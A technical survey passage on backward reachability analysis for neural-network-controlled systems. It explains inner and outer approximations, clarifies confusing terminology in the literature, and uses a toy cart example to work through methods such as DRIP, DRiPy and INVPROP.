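Many systems have both a free control input and a disturbance. In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, Wetzlinger and Althoff assume that the input is chosen first and that the disturbance can then depend on it. Their minimal set contains the states from which, for every input, some disturbance leads into the target. Their maximal set contains the states from which at least one input leads into the target under every disturbance. Because other researchers use "minimal" and "maximal" with a different order of quantifiers, they label the minimal set AE ("for all, there exists") and the maximal set EA ("there exists, for all").

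The backward reachable set can depend on whether the input is chosen before or after the disturbance is known. Suppose the cart's input can be any value in [−1, 0] and a push of up to 0.3 can act in either direction. If the controller must choose the input before the push, there is no state from which it can guarantee reaching T, because the possible next states span an interval of length 0.6 and T has length 0.5. If it can measure the push first, it can reach T from every state in [0.55, 1.45].

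For linear systems, Wetzlinger and Althoff compute both sets by growing and shrinking the target. If the push on the cart is at most 0.1, the method finds the maximal set by first shrinking T to [0.35, 0.65], so that no push can carry the cart out of T. It then takes all the states from which some input leads into this smaller interval, which gives [0.35, 1.65]. For the minimal set, the method first grows T to [0.15, 0.85], the positions from which some push can carry the cart into T, and then keeps only the states from which every input leads into that interval. The set is still empty because the interval has length 0.7 and the inputs span a length of 1.

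For the same reasons as with a fixed controller, they use an outer approximation of the minimal set for collision avoidance and an inner approximation of the maximal set for reaching goals. They give both kinds of approximation for sets at one exact time, but for a whole time interval they give only an outer one for the minimal set and an inner one for the maximal set. In computing the outer approximation of the minimal set and the inner approximation of the maximal set, they overestimate the effect of the disturbance and underestimate the effect of the control. This enlarges the minimal set and shrinks the maximal one, which is the safe direction for each.

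Their quadrotor tests show the same dependence. In a six-variable model that must avoid descending into the ground, reducing the disturbance tenfold shrank the minimal set, and doubling the thrust range shrank it further. In a 12-variable model that must return to a safe region around hovering, a wider range of inputs enlarged the maximal set and an added disturbance shrank it. On a four-variable pursuit game, the method computed each set in about 0.1 seconds, while a standard solver that divides the state space into a grid with 35 points per variable took more than 190 seconds. For a platoon of trucks with 2,001 state variables, the method took 84 seconds to compute the outer approximation of the minimal set at a single time.

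These results concern linear systems and what some controller could do. To certify a particular network, an engineer needs that network's must-reach and may-reach sets. For example, if the cart starts at 0.4, the input 0 keeps it between 0.3 and 0.5 under every push, so 0.4 is in the maximal set [0.35, 1.65]. But the network applies −0.2 at 0.4, so the cart can end up at 0.1.

### Reaching the target without leaving the allowed region

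A system may also have to respect limits on the way, such as a maximum tilt or the edge of a road. Xue, Fränzle and Zhan (2018), in *Inner-Approximating Reachable Sets for Polynomial Systems with Time-Varying Uncertainties*, study systems whose laws of motion are polynomials with uncertain parameters that may change over time. Their backward reachable set contains the states from which every trajectory is in the target at a fixed final time and obeys the limits until then, however the parameters vary. This is a must-reach set with the limits as an added condition. They contrast it with a larger set from earlier work on controlled systems, which contains the states from which *some* input achieves the same result. The earlier work computed outer approximations of that larger set. Xue and colleagues choose inner approximations because every state in one has the desired property.

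They start from a function that gives, for each starting state, the worst violation of any requirement under the worst uncertainty. A state is in the backward reachable set exactly when this number is zero or less. Calculating the function exactly means solving a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, a partial differential equation that solvers usually handle on a grid, so the cost grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Xue and colleagues look instead for a polynomial ψ(x, t) with three properties:

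- ψ never increases along a trajectory, under any admissible uncertainty.
- At every time, ψ is at least as large as the violation of the limits.
- At the final time, ψ is also at least as large as the violation of the target.

If ψ starts at or below zero, it stays there. The violations are then also at or below zero, so the trajectory obeys the limits and ends in the target. The states where ψ(x, 0) ≤ 0 therefore form an inner approximation.

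For the one-step cart with a push of at most 0.1, the worst violation of T at positive x is |0.5x − 0.5| − 0.15, which is zero or less exactly on the must-reach set [0.7, 1.3]. The polynomial 0.5(x − 1)² − 0.025 is never below the worst violation in D, so the set where it is zero or less, x between about 0.78 and 1.22, is a correct inner approximation. A polynomial closer to the worst violation would give a larger inner approximation.

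To find a good polynomial, Xue and colleagues solve a single semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. The program minimises the integral of ψ(x, 0), because a lower function gives a larger inner set. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a sequence of such polynomials exists whose inner sets fill the interior of the true set, up to a part of zero volume. A ReLU is not a polynomial, so the method does not directly apply to the networks in most neural feedback loops.

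### The sets and their quantifiers

The table's values for the cart assume that a free controller can apply any input in [−1, 0] and that the push, where there is one, is at most 0.1.

| Set | A state belongs to it if | Cart | Useful approximation | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must-reach set | the network's input leads into T for every disturbance | [0.7, 1.3] | inner | from any state inside, this network reaches the goal |
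| May-reach set | the network's input leads into T for some disturbance | [0.3, 1.7] | outer | from any state outside, this network avoids the obstacle |
| Backreachable set, no disturbance | some input leads into T | [0.25, 1.75] | outer | from any state outside, every controller within the limits avoids the obstacle |
| Minimal set, no disturbance | every input leads into T | empty | outer | from any state outside, some input avoids the obstacle |
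| Maximal set with disturbance | some input leads into T for every disturbance | [0.35, 1.65] | inner | from any state inside, some input surely reaches the goal |
| Minimal set with disturbance | for every input, some disturbance leads into T | empty | outer | from any state outside, some input surely avoids the obstacle |
| Must-reach set with limits on the way | for every disturbance, the system ends in T and obeys the limits until then | [0.7, 1.3] if the only limit is D | inner | from any state inside, the system reaches the goal without breaking a limit |

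## How do the two get confused?

Researchers give the sets in this table different names and symbols, and sometimes use the same name or symbol for two different sets. A reader who assumes that a name or symbol means the same thing in two papers can mistake an inner set for an outer one. Some researchers also define and compute a set correctly but describe it incorrectly in words.

### The same symbol for an inner and an outer set

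Everett and colleagues write P for the backprojection set, the states from which the network leads the system into the target. They write P̄ for their approximation of it and prove that P̄ ⊆ P, so their P̄ is an inner set. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022), a conference paper that builds on this work, uses the same name and symbols, but its P̄ contains P and is therefore an outer set. P̄ is also an outer set in the longer paper by Rober and colleagues from later that year.

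The two methods are easy to mix up because they begin the same way. Both put a box around the backreachable set and relax the network over that box. Everett and colleagues then keep the states that lead to the target for *every* control input within the relaxation's bounds, while Rober and colleagues look for those that lead there for *some* input within the bounds. Both algorithms return a list of sets P̄, and both papers call these sets approximations of the backprojection set.

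For the cart, with the relaxation over the whole domain, the "every" version gives [1, 1.5] and the "some" version gives [0.5, 1.67]. An engineer who mistakes one for the other could approve a starting state from which the system hits an obstacle or misses its goal.

The bar has no fixed meaning within the 2021 paper either. Everett and colleagues also put it over their forward reachable sets and the box around the backreachable set, both of which are outer sets. In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, Wetzlinger and Althoff avoid the problem by using a hat for outer sets, an inverted hat for inner sets and no mark for exact ones. In any other paper, it is safest to ignore the symbol and find the theorem that states which set contains which.

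Everett and colleagues write that the target in their backward method may be a goal or a region to avoid, and that "either way" the method can guarantee that the system reaches or avoids it. Their inner sets support only the guarantee of reaching it. The box around the backreachable set could prove avoidance for one step, because no admissible input leads into the target from outside the box. But for earlier steps, the algorithm computes the box from the last inner set it computed, which may have left out dangerous states. If that inner set is empty, the next box is empty too, and an engineer who relied on it would conclude that every starting state is safe.

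### Which controller does "backward reachable" refer to?

Everett and colleagues define the backward reachable set as the states from which at least one admissible input leads into the target. They use "backprojection set" for the states from which the network's own input does so. Akinwande and colleagues call this second set the backward reachable set. They explain that Rober and colleagues needed the distinction because Rober's method requires limits on the control input, whereas theirs does not.

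Akinwande and colleagues describe the older meaning as the states that reach the target "under any admissible control". "Any" can mean "some" or "every", and only "some" matches the older definition. For the cart with inputs in [−1, 0], the set is [0.25, 1.75] if "any" means "some" and empty if it means "every".

An engineer who assumes that an outer set computed for one network covers all controllers may trust a proof that no longer applies after she retrains the network. For example, the state 1.7 is outside the cart's outer set [0.5, 1.67], and the original network keeps the cart out of T by moving it to 0.85. If the retrained network applies −1 at that state, the cart moves to 0.7 and hits the obstacle.

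The older control literature has similar difficulties. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) describes the maximal backward reachable set as the states from which the system "is guaranteed to reach" the target. This holds only if the controller chooses a suitable input, since "maximal" means that the control makes the set as large as possible. The paper defines the minimal set by what happens for all possible controls, but describes the minimal tube as the states that "could lead to danger". The states that could lead to danger under some control make up the maximal tube. From x = 1, the cart can enter T with the input −0.5, but it can also stay at 1 forever with the input 0, so x = 1 is in the maximal tube but not the minimal tube.

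### A misstated guarantee

Rober and colleagues devote a short section of their longer paper to choosing between over- and under-approximations. They correctly explain that an under-approximation can show that a set of states is guaranteed to go to a goal. However, they incorrectly write that over-approximations are useful for checking whether a set of states is "guaranteed to go to an obstacle/avoid set". An over-approximation contains every state that goes to the obstacle, so it can show that states outside it are guaranteed not to go there. It does not show that any state inside it will.

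The error is confined to that sentence. Rober and colleagues prove that their sets contain the true ones, and they certify safety only when the starting region and the outer sets do not overlap. In their related-work section, they explain why under-approximations are the wrong choice for safety. They also use the correct wording in the conference paper, where they look for all states from which the network *could* drive the system into an obstacle. The faulty sentence has the same form as the one about goals, which may be why it contains the word "guaranteed".

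Just before it, they write that over-approximations can be used to check whether it is possible for a state to reach the target. That is correct if "possible" refers to the relaxed system. From 1.6, the relaxed cart can move to states between 0.7 and 0.8, some of which are in T. The actual cart moves to 0.8, which is outside T.

The same confusion appears in descriptions of failed checks. For the robot that steers above or below an obstacle, a figure caption in the longer paper says that the forward method "incorrectly labels as dangerous" a safe situation. But an overlap between a forward outer set and the obstacle proves neither danger nor safety, so the result was inconclusive rather than wrong. An earlier caption correctly says that an overlap means safety "cannot be certified". Rober and colleagues also write that their backward method can "detect failures" in a controller, after the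 method's outer sets grew to cover the starting region. They had trained the failure into the controller, so it was real, but the overlap alone would not have proved it.

### Boxes around samples

Rober and colleagues tighten their outer sets by splitting the box around the backreachable set into pieces and relaxing the network over each piece separately. To decide where to split, they simulate random states from the box, keep those that reach the target, and put the smallest box, Q, around them. They call Q an under-approximation of the true backward reachable set and conclude that there is no reason to split inside it.

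Q can be neither an under-approximation nor an over-approximation. In the loop x' = |x|, the states that lead to [0.25, 0.75] are those in [−0.75, −0.25] and [0.25, 0.75]. Suppose the successful samples are −0.6, −0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, so Q = [−0.6, 0.7]. About 38% of Q lies between the two intervals, and no state there reaches the target. For example, a system that starts at 0 stays there forever. Q also leaves out 0.72, which does reach the target.

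With two or more state variables, Q can be wrong even if the true set is convex. If the true set is a disc and the samples include points near its top, bottom, left and right, Q is almost the square around the disc. About a fifth of that square lies outside the disc, in the corners.

The mistake does no harm in this algorithm, because Q still lies inside the final outer set. That set is a single box that the algorithm puts around all the pieces after processing them. It contains every state that reaches the target, including all the successful samples. Q is the smallest box around those samples, so it lies inside the final box, and splitting inside Q cannot make the final box smaller. In the loop x' = |x|, the final box must contain −0.75 and 0.75, so it covers the gap between the pieces however finely the algorithm splits.

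A badly placed Q can waste computing time, but the outer set is still valid because the pieces cover the whole backreachable box and the relaxation holds on each piece. If the algorithm kept the pieces separate instead of boxing them together, splitting inside Q could remove the gap from the result. Skipping those splits would then make the outer set looser, though still correct.

Using Q to certify a goal would be an error, because an engineer might then start the system at 0. A sampled box needs a forward check, like the one Akinwande and colleagues run, before anyone uses it to certify a goal.

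Rober and colleagues also use a sampled box to measure tightness. They define the error as the area of the outer set minus the area of the tightest box around the true set, divided by the area of that box, which they estimate by simulation. On a system with two state variables, their recommended algorithm had an error of 4.68 at the last step, so its outer set was 5.68 times as large as the box around the samples. The outer set could be even larger relative to the true set itself. For x' = |x|, the outer set [−0.75, 0.75] would have an error of zero, although a third of it never reaches the target.

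### One backward set becomes two

*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (January 2026) describes an early version of the strategy later published as FABRIC. It defines only one backward set, the must-reach set, which contains the states from which every admissible disturbance leads into the target, and uses it for both goals and obstacles. The paper claims that it is sufficient for avoiding the obstacle that none of the obstacle's backward sets contains a starting state.

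The condition for obstacles is not sufficient when the disturbance can take more than one value. Suppose T is an obstacle, the push on the cart is at most 0.1 either way, and the cart starts in [1.4, 1.5]. The one-step must-reach set is [0.7, 1.3], the two-step set is [1.6, 2], and the sets are empty from three steps on. Neither T nor any of these sets overlaps the starting region, so the condition holds. But with no push, the cart moves into [0.7, 0.75], which is inside the obstacle. The starting region is outside the one-step must-reach set only because a push of 0.1 to the right would keep the cart out of T.

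The algorithm in the January paper does not have this flaw. To find the outer box, it minimises and maximises each state variable over all pairs of a state and an admissible disturbance that lead into the target, so the box covers the may-reach set. For the cart, that box contains at least [0.3, 1.7], which overlaps the starting region, so the safety check correctly fails. To find an inner set, the algorithm looks for a region whose next states all stay in the target, which approximates the must-reach set.

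The January method thus approximated two different sets under one name. For the cart, even an exact computation would give [0.7, 1.3] and [0.3, 1.7], but a reader who compared the method's inner and outer sets would attribute the whole difference to imprecise computation.

In the March paper, Akinwande and colleagues replace the single backward set with separate must-reach and may-reach sets. They use the may-reach set for obstacles, which makes the obstacle condition correct. They also add an operating domain, which the January version lacked, to the definition of the system and search for the outer box only inside that domain.

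### Five questions for a published claim

A reader can check what a published guarantee covers by answering five questions.

1. What is the target? It may be a goal or an unsafe set, and it may restrict speeds or angles as well as positions.
2. Does the claim concern states inside the set or outside it? A claim about every state inside needs an inner set, and a claim about every state outside needs an outer set.
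3. Does the claim hold for some or for every disturbance, and for this network or for other controllers too? Everett and colleagues handle process and sensor noise in their forward analysis, but they assume no noise in the backward part. Their inner sets do not guarantee that the system reaches the goal when there is noise.
4. Over which domain and time span does it hold? A set for exactly three steps doesn't cover two steps, and a discrete-time proof doesn't cover the motion between steps.
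5. Which system is the proof about? It may be a simplified model or a changed network. Rober and colleagues note that an earlier method by Bak and others alters the network in a preprocessing step, which can change its behaviour.

Rober and colleagues prove that a quadrotor starting about 5 units from an obstacle avoids it over six steps. Their claim concerns starting states outside an outer set, which is the right combination for proving avoidance. The proof applies to one particular network without disturbances, and it assumes that the operating domain contains every state the vehicle could have come from. It uses a linear model that treats each direction of motion separately and advances in one-second steps.

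The state consists of three positions and three velocities, and the target is a box that extends 1 unit either side of its centre in all six. The target therefore contains only states in which the quadrotor is at the obstacle's position *and* moves at a speed of at most 1 in each direction. The quadrotor can go faster than that, because the formula that the network imitates can change its sideways speed by up to 4 in a single step. It stayed clear of the obstacle in the simulated runs. But the proof does not rule out that it passes through the obstacle's position at a sideways speed of 1.5, because that state is not in the target. To rule this out, the target would have to include every speed the quadrotor can reach.

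## What must an over-approximation contain before it can certify safety?

An outer set certifies safety only if it contains every state from which the system enters the obstacle. Even with the right target, which was the issue in the quadrotor example, the set can leave out a dangerous state if the bounds on the network fail somewhere, the operating domain is too small, or the engineer skips a time step or misreads the output of a solver that stopped early.

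### The "exists" test

The cart's outer set [0.5, 1.67] comes from two straight lines around its one neuron. Write r = max(x, 0) for the neuron's output. Over the domain [−2, 2], r never rises above the line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so r ≤ 0.5x + 1. It never falls below x, so r ≥ x. The next state is x' = x − 0.5r, which is smallest when r is largest. The two lines therefore give

x − 0.5(0.5x + 1) ≤ x' ≤ x − 0.5x, or 0.75x − 0.5 ≤ x' ≤ 0.5x.

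For each state, the relaxation allows an interval of next states, and the true next state is one of them. The "exists" test keeps a state if at least one next state in its interval lies in the target. (The "for all" test, which gives inner sets, keeps it only if the whole interval does.) For T = [0.25, 0.75], the upper end of the interval must be at least 0.25 and the lower end at most 0.75:

0.5x ≥ 0.25 and 0.75x − 0.5 ≤ 0.75.

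The first condition gives x ≥ 0.5 and the second gives x ≤ 5/3.

Every state that leads to T passes this test, because its true next state lies in both T and the interval that the relaxation allows. This holds for any valid bounds, however loose. For example, using r ≥ 0 as the lower line is also valid and gives x' ≤ x instead of x' ≤ 0.5x. The test then keeps [0.25, 1.67], which is larger but still an outer set.

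With several state variables, Rober and colleagues put a box around the states that pass the test. They do this in three steps:

1. They ignore the network and use the control limits to find a box around the backreachable set.
2. They relax the network over that box. For linear dynamics they use CROWN, a tool that computes straight-line bounds on a network's output by working back through its layers.
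3. For each state variable, they find the smallest and the largest value among the states in the box that pass the test.

Steps 1 and 3 each require solving two optimisation problems per state variable. With linear dynamics, these are linear programs, which computers solve quickly. With nonlinear dynamics, Rober and colleagues enclose the dynamics between piecewise-linear bounds and encode the ReLU network exactly using binary variables, so the problems become mixed-integer linear programs. For the cart, the steps return the exact set [0.5, 1.5] because the relaxation has no error over the backreachable set.

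Rober and colleagues presented the first version of this procedure in the 2022 conference paper and tested it on the robot that steers above or below an obstacle. Forward analysis succeeded when the whole starting region lay above the obstacle's centre line, but failed when the region straddled it. Splitting the region in two would have helped only if the cut had followed the network's boundary between "go above" and "go below", which is hard to find.

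### All predecessors must lie in the domain

Straight-line bounds on a network hold only over the region a tool computed them for, and that region has to contain every predecessor of the target. Suppose an engineer computes the neuron's upper line for [−1, 1], which gives r ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, and then uses it over [−2, 2]. The test now keeps only [0.5, 1.33]. It rejects 1.4, where the neuron outputs 1.4 but the line allows at most 1.2. From 1.4 the cart moves to 0.7 and hits the obstacle.

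The backreachable box avoids this mistake because it contains every predecessor in the operating domain. Rober and colleagues assume that this domain contains all possible previous states. For the cart, a start at x = 2.5 breaks the assumption, because 2.5 lies outside the domain [−2, 2]. From there the cart moves to 1.25 and then to 0.625, which is inside T. An engineer who called 2.5 safe because it lies outside every computed set would be wrong.

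She could limit her claims to starts inside the domain D, but this is not enough if the system can leave D and come back. Suppose a different controller gives the loop x' = 5.5 − 2x. From 1.5 the system moves to 2.5, outside D, and then to 0.5, inside T. The only one-step predecessors of T are the states from 2.375 to 2.625, which all lie outside D. The one-step set computed within D is therefore empty, and so are all the sets that an algorithm computes from it. Every start in D outside T then appears safe, including 1.5.

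Forward analysis can close this gap. If the forward outer sets computed from the starting region stay inside D at every step, no run from that region leaves D. These sets may be tight enough for this even when they are too loose to show that the system avoids the obstacle. In their nonlinear models, Rober and colleagues instead clip every state to the limits of the domain, so the model cannot leave it. The real vehicle must then have the same limits. They do not clip states in linear models, because that would make the models nonlinear.

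A mismatch between the starting region and the domain has the same effect. In the appendix of the FABRIC paper, Akinwande and colleagues give their car model a domain of speeds from −1 to 1 but starting speeds from 1.5 to 1.51. One of these ranges is probably a misprint, since their definition requires the starting states to lie in the domain. With the ranges as printed, a purely backward safety check would pass for any controller, because a set restricted to the domain could not contain any starting state. Their combined strategy runs backward for only the last three of 50 steps, so the mismatch would matter only if the car were still moving faster than 1 by then.

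### Every step of the horizon needs a set

A backward set for exactly t steps contains no information about a collision after t + 1 steps. With the faulty controller in the conference paper, the robot reached the obstacle after six one-second steps, and the fifth and sixth outer sets overlapped the starting region. If Rober and colleagues had computed only the first four sets, the check would have passed. That result would have been correct for four steps but would have missed the collision at the sixth.

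For the same reason, the combined forward and backward check of Akinwande and colleagues uses all the backward sets. Comparing the last forward set with only the earliest backward set would miss a run that hits the obstacle sooner.

A few sets cover every horizon when the one-step outer set lies entirely inside the target. A system can then be in the target at the next step only if it is there now, so a system that starts outside can never enter. Rober and colleagues prove a general form of this result. In their quadrotor example, the first outer set lay inside the target, so they could stop after one step. The argument does not apply to the cart, because its outer set [0.5, 1.67] extends beyond T = [0.25, 0.75].

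In the general form, if an outer set lies inside the *exact* set for fewer steps, the sets computed up to that point also cover all earlier times. Lying inside another outer set is not always enough, because that set may contain extra states whose predecessors no one has computed.

### The bound a solver has proved

Mixed-integer programs can take hours, so engineers set time limits. A solver that stops early usually has the best solution it found and a proven bound that no solution can beat. Suppose it is looking for the largest x that passes the cart's test, and the correct answer is 1.67. When time runs out, it may have found the state 1.2 and proved that no state above 1.9 passes.

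The outer set must use the solver's proved bound. With 1.9 as its right end, the set is larger than necessary but still contains every dangerous state. A right end of 1.2 would leave out 1.4, from which the cart hits the obstacle. When the solver is looking for a smallest value, the outer set needs the proved lower bound. The engineer can treat the outer set as empty only if the solver has proved that no state satisfies the constraints, not if it merely stopped without finding one.

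Akinwande and colleagues follow this rule. In their outer-set tests, they limited each solver call to 900 seconds and reported only certified bounds. A solver that times out therefore produces a larger box, but the guarantee still holds.

### What a loose set costs

If an outer set meets these conditions, it can be loose only by including extra states. Those states can cause a false alarm about a safe starting region, but they cannot make the set miss a dangerous one.

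Rober and colleagues trace the looseness in a single step to two causes. The first is the relaxation, of the network when the dynamics are linear and of the laws of motion when they are not. The second is the box. Take a point with position p and velocity v that coasts for one step, so that p' = p + v and v' = v, and let the target be the square where both lie between −1 and 1. The states that lead there form a slanted parallelogram with an area of 4. The smallest box around it runs from −2 to 2 in position and from −1 to 1 in velocity, an area of 8. Half of the box never reaches the target, although the calculation has no error in its dynamics. (Over several steps both errors can build up.)

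Splitting the region reduces the first kind of error, but every piece needs its own linear programs. For the quadrotor, splitting each of the six variables into equal parts required at least five parts per variable, or 15,625 pieces in all. With fewer parts, the analysis wrongly flagged the quadrotor as unsafe. This split took 1,365 seconds, even after Rober and colleagues had sped up the software. Splitting first where the set was loosest proved the same result in 28 seconds.

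An engineer can also split the target. Each part has a smaller backreachable box than the whole target, and the union of the parts' outer sets contains every predecessor of the whole. In *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), Rober, Everett and colleagues combined both kinds of splitting and reduced the error by nearly a factor of ten for the same computing time.

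### Shrinking the domain

*DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) introduced the repeated domain shrinking that Akinwande and colleagues use. It starts from the backreachable box, which is large if the control limits are wide. The first outer set contains every predecessor of the target, so bounds that hold on that set hold at every predecessor, and the next set, computed from those bounds, is also an outer set. Each set lies inside the one before, so the engineer can stop after any round.

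One repetition was enough for the cart's usual target, but a target around the painted line needs more. Let T = [−0.25, 0.25], for which the exact set is [−0.25, 0.5]. Relaxing the neuron over [−2, 2] gives the outer set [−0.5, 1]. Relaxing it again over [−0.5, 1] gives the upper line r ≤ (2/3)(x + 0.5), so x' ≥ (2/3)x − 1/6 and the outer set shrinks to [−0.5, 0.63]. The third round gives [−0.5, 0.54] and the fourth [−0.5, 0.52], with the right ends rounded up.

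The right end approaches the exact value of 0.5, but the left end never moves because it depends on the line x' ≤ 0.5x, which stays the same in every round. At −0.4, for example, this line allows a next state of −0.2, which is inside T, although the cart really stays at −0.4. If the engineer adds the second lower line, r ≥ 0, she also gets x' ≤ x, and the left end becomes −0.25 in the first round.

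DRIP also replaces the box with a polytope, a shape with flat sides that may slant. For each flat side of the target, the algorithm computes a straight-line bound on how far the next state lies beyond that side. This bound becomes one side of the outer set, so the engineer doesn't have to choose the directions. For the coasting point, it would return the parallelogram instead of the box. Everett and colleagues report bounds up to 371 times tighter than earlier methods, in about 0.3 seconds. However, each round adds sides, and the finished polytope is the target for the next step back, so the number of sides can grow exponentially with the number of time steps.

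DRIP requires linear dynamics. Akinwande and colleagues extended the idea to nonlinear systems with DRiPy. In each round, DRiPy encodes the network and piecewise-linear bounds on the dynamics over the current domain, then computes a box that becomes the new domain. It stops when a round shrinks the domain's volume by less than about 1%, or after ten rounds.

They compared DRiPy with HyBReach-MILP, Rober and colleagues' method for nonlinear dynamics. The test systems were TORA, a cart with an actuator; Unicycle, a car model; and Attitude, the aircraft model. The first two have four state variables and Attitude has six. For each system they trained a small, a medium and a large network, and computed backward five steps from the region to be avoided.

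| System and network | HyBReach-MILP: time, volume | DRiPy, no refinement: time, volume | DRiPy, refined: time, volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 1.14 s, 0.144 | 1.63 s, 0.167 | 5.17 s, 0.0416 |
| TORA, medium | 1.14 s, 0.139 | 2.63 s, 0.157 | 5.20 s, 0.0411 |
| TORA, large | 1.40 s, 0.144 | 2.53 s, 0.166 | 6.68 s, 0.0416 |
| Unicycle, small | 5,501 s, 1,840 | 60.6 s, 151 | 1,898 s, 40 |
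| Unicycle, medium | 4,981 s, 1,700 | 55.0 s, 151 | 125 s, 42 |
| Unicycle, large | 4,740 s, 1,820 | 101 s, 151 | 1,611 s, 42 |
| Attitude, small | 1,872 s, 373,000 | 77.8 s, 25,700 | 1,166 s, 125 |
| Attitude, medium | 1,903 s, 373,000 | 91.5 s, 25,700 | 1,060 s, 125 |
| Attitude, large | 2,257 s, 373,000 | 146 s, 25,700 | 627 s, 125 |

On TORA, HyBReach-MILP was faster than DRiPy without refinement, and its set was tighter because it represents the dynamics more precisely. Refinement took a few extra seconds and made DRiPy's set about 3.5 times smaller than HyBReach-MILP's. On the two harder systems, DRiPy's refined sets were more than 40 and more than 2,900 times smaller than HyBReach-MILP's, and DRiPy still finished sooner.

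The Attitude volumes are easier to interpret as shares of the operating domain, whose volume is about 593,000. HyBReach-MILP's box fills 63% of the domain, so it would raise an alarm for most starting points. The unrefined DRiPy box fills 4.3%, and the refined one about 0.02%.

Part of the difference comes from the time limit. HyBReach-MILP often reached its limit of 900 seconds per solver call, and its volumes reflect the bounds it had proved by then, so it might have produced smaller sets with more time. On Attitude it also used the coarser setting. The comparison shows which tool gives the smaller set within a fixed time, but not how close that set is to the exact one.

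### Bounding the preimage from outside

DRIP narrows the range of states. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVPROP, which also narrows the range of every neuron inside the network. INVPROP looks for straight cuts with all predecessors of the target on one side. For a chosen direction, the best cut lies at the smallest value that any predecessor takes in that direction. Any lower value also gives a valid cut, so the algorithm only needs a lower bound.

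It finds one by adding a penalty for missing the target. For the cart, the direction is x itself and the target requires x' ≥ 0.25. Take any number γ ≥ 0. For every predecessor of T, 0.25 − x' is zero or negative, so

x ≥ x + γ(0.25 − x').

The relaxation gives x' ≤ 0.5x. Replacing x' with this upper limit can only make the right-hand side smaller:

x ≥ 0.25γ + (1 − 0.5γ)x.

The smallest value of the right-hand side over [−2, 2] is therefore a lower bound on every predecessor. It is −2 for γ = 0, −0.75 for γ = 1, 0.5 for γ = 2 and −0.25 for γ = 3. All four bounds are correct, and the tightest, x ≥ 0.5, gives the exact left end of the set.

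A real network has many such multipliers, and INVPROP improves them by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment used to train networks. It runs on graphics processors and needs no linear-programming solver. The current value is a proven bound whenever INVPROP stops, so stopping early does not make the result invalid.

INVPROP applies the same calculation to the neurons. A ReLU's straight-line bounds depend on the range of its input, and most tools derive that range only from the network's input states. In backward analysis this range is almost useless, because those states can lie anywhere in the domain. Kotha and colleagues also use the requirement that the output lie in the target. For the cart, this requirement narrows the neuron's input from [−2, 2] to [0.5, 1.67], where the neuron is always on. In a deep network, a tighter range in one layer tightens the ranges in layers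 before and after it, so the algorithm repeatedly updates all the layers. On a model with position and velocity, ten steps back from the target, this repetition shrank the outer set's volume by about four orders of magnitude.

Kotha and colleagues report outer sets more than 2,500 times tighter on that model than those from Rober and colleagues' 2022 methods, computed 2.5 times faster. On the six-variable quadrotor, they report sets 257 times tighter, computed in less than a third of the time. However, the cuts produce a convex set, so for the loop x' = |x| the set would cover the gap between the two pieces unless the engineer split the domain.

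### When the inclusion is only probable

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) addresses the difficulty of proof by using statistical guarantees. Computing preimage bounds is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP-complete problem. The paper's method, RF-ProVe, trains an ensemble of randomised decision trees to propose input regions that have a desired output property, then refines the regions by drawing more samples. It guarantees, with high confidence, how pure the regions are and how much of the preimage they cover.

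To certify safety, the regions must cover the whole preimage, because any state they miss would be wrongly certified as safe. Suppose a set covers 99% of the cart's predecessors [0.5, 1.5] but leaves out the last 1%, from 1.49 to 1.5. An engineer might start the cart at 1.495 because that point lies outside the set, and the cart would move to 0.7475, just inside the obstacle.

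## How do linear bounds on a network give states that surely reach the goal?

The same linear bounds that give outer sets can also give an inner set for a goal if each state must meet a stricter condition.

### The "for all" test

The "for all" test keeps a state only if every next state that the relaxation allows lies in the target. The true next state is one of them, so it lies in the target too.

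For the cart, the lines over [−2, 2] allow next states from 0.75x − 0.5 to 0.5x. With T = [0.25, 0.75], the test requires

0.75x − 0.5 ≥ 0.25 and 0.5x ≤ 0.75.

The first condition gives x ≥ 1 and the second gives x ≤ 1.5, so the inner set is [1, 1.5]. The cart moves from 0.7 to 0.35, but the test rejects 0.7 because the linear bounds also allow a next state of 0.025.

Loose bounds affect this test more than the "exists" test. If the engineer replaces the lower line r ≥ x on the neuron's output with the looser r ≥ 0, next states can go up to x instead of 0.5x. A state now has to satisfy both x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 0.75, so the inner set is empty. This happens because the interval of allowed next states has length 0.25x + 0.5, which is longer than T for every positive x. The outer set from the same lines is [0.25, 1.67], only 0.25 longer than before. The empty inner set is correct, but the engineer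 cannot tell from it whether the controller is bad or the bounds are loose.

The inner set also depends on the width of the goal. If the cart only had to end at 0.25 or beyond, the upper end of the interval would not matter, and either lower line would give the inner set [1, 2].

Splitting the domain at 0 removes the problem, because the neuron is then always off in one piece and always on in the other. The "for all" and "exists" tests then both give the exact set, [0.5, 1.5]. Splitting elsewhere helps less. For example, with the original lower line r ≥ x, splitting at 1 gives the inner set [0.7, 1.5], because the neuron can still be on or off in the left piece.

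### Why the inner set has to keep its shape

With several state variables, each flat side of the target gives one inequality, so the inner set is a polytope whose sides may slant. A box around this polytope may include states that miss the goal. For example, if the coasting point's goal is the square from −1 to 1 in both position and velocity, the inner set is a slanted parallelogram. The box around it contains the state with position 2 and velocity 1, from which the point coasts to position 3, outside the goal.

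A box may replace the polytope only if it fits inside. The largest box inside the parallelogram runs from −0.5 to 0.5 in both variables. Its area is 1 and the parallelogram's is 4, so the engineer would lose three quarters of the good states. The methods below therefore store their inner sets as lists of inequalities.

### A formula for linear dynamics

For linear dynamics, x' = Ax + Bu + c, and a box-shaped target, Everett and colleagues turned the "for all" test into a formula. As in Rober and colleagues' method, CROWN gives an upper and a lower linear bound on each control input over a box around the backreachable set.

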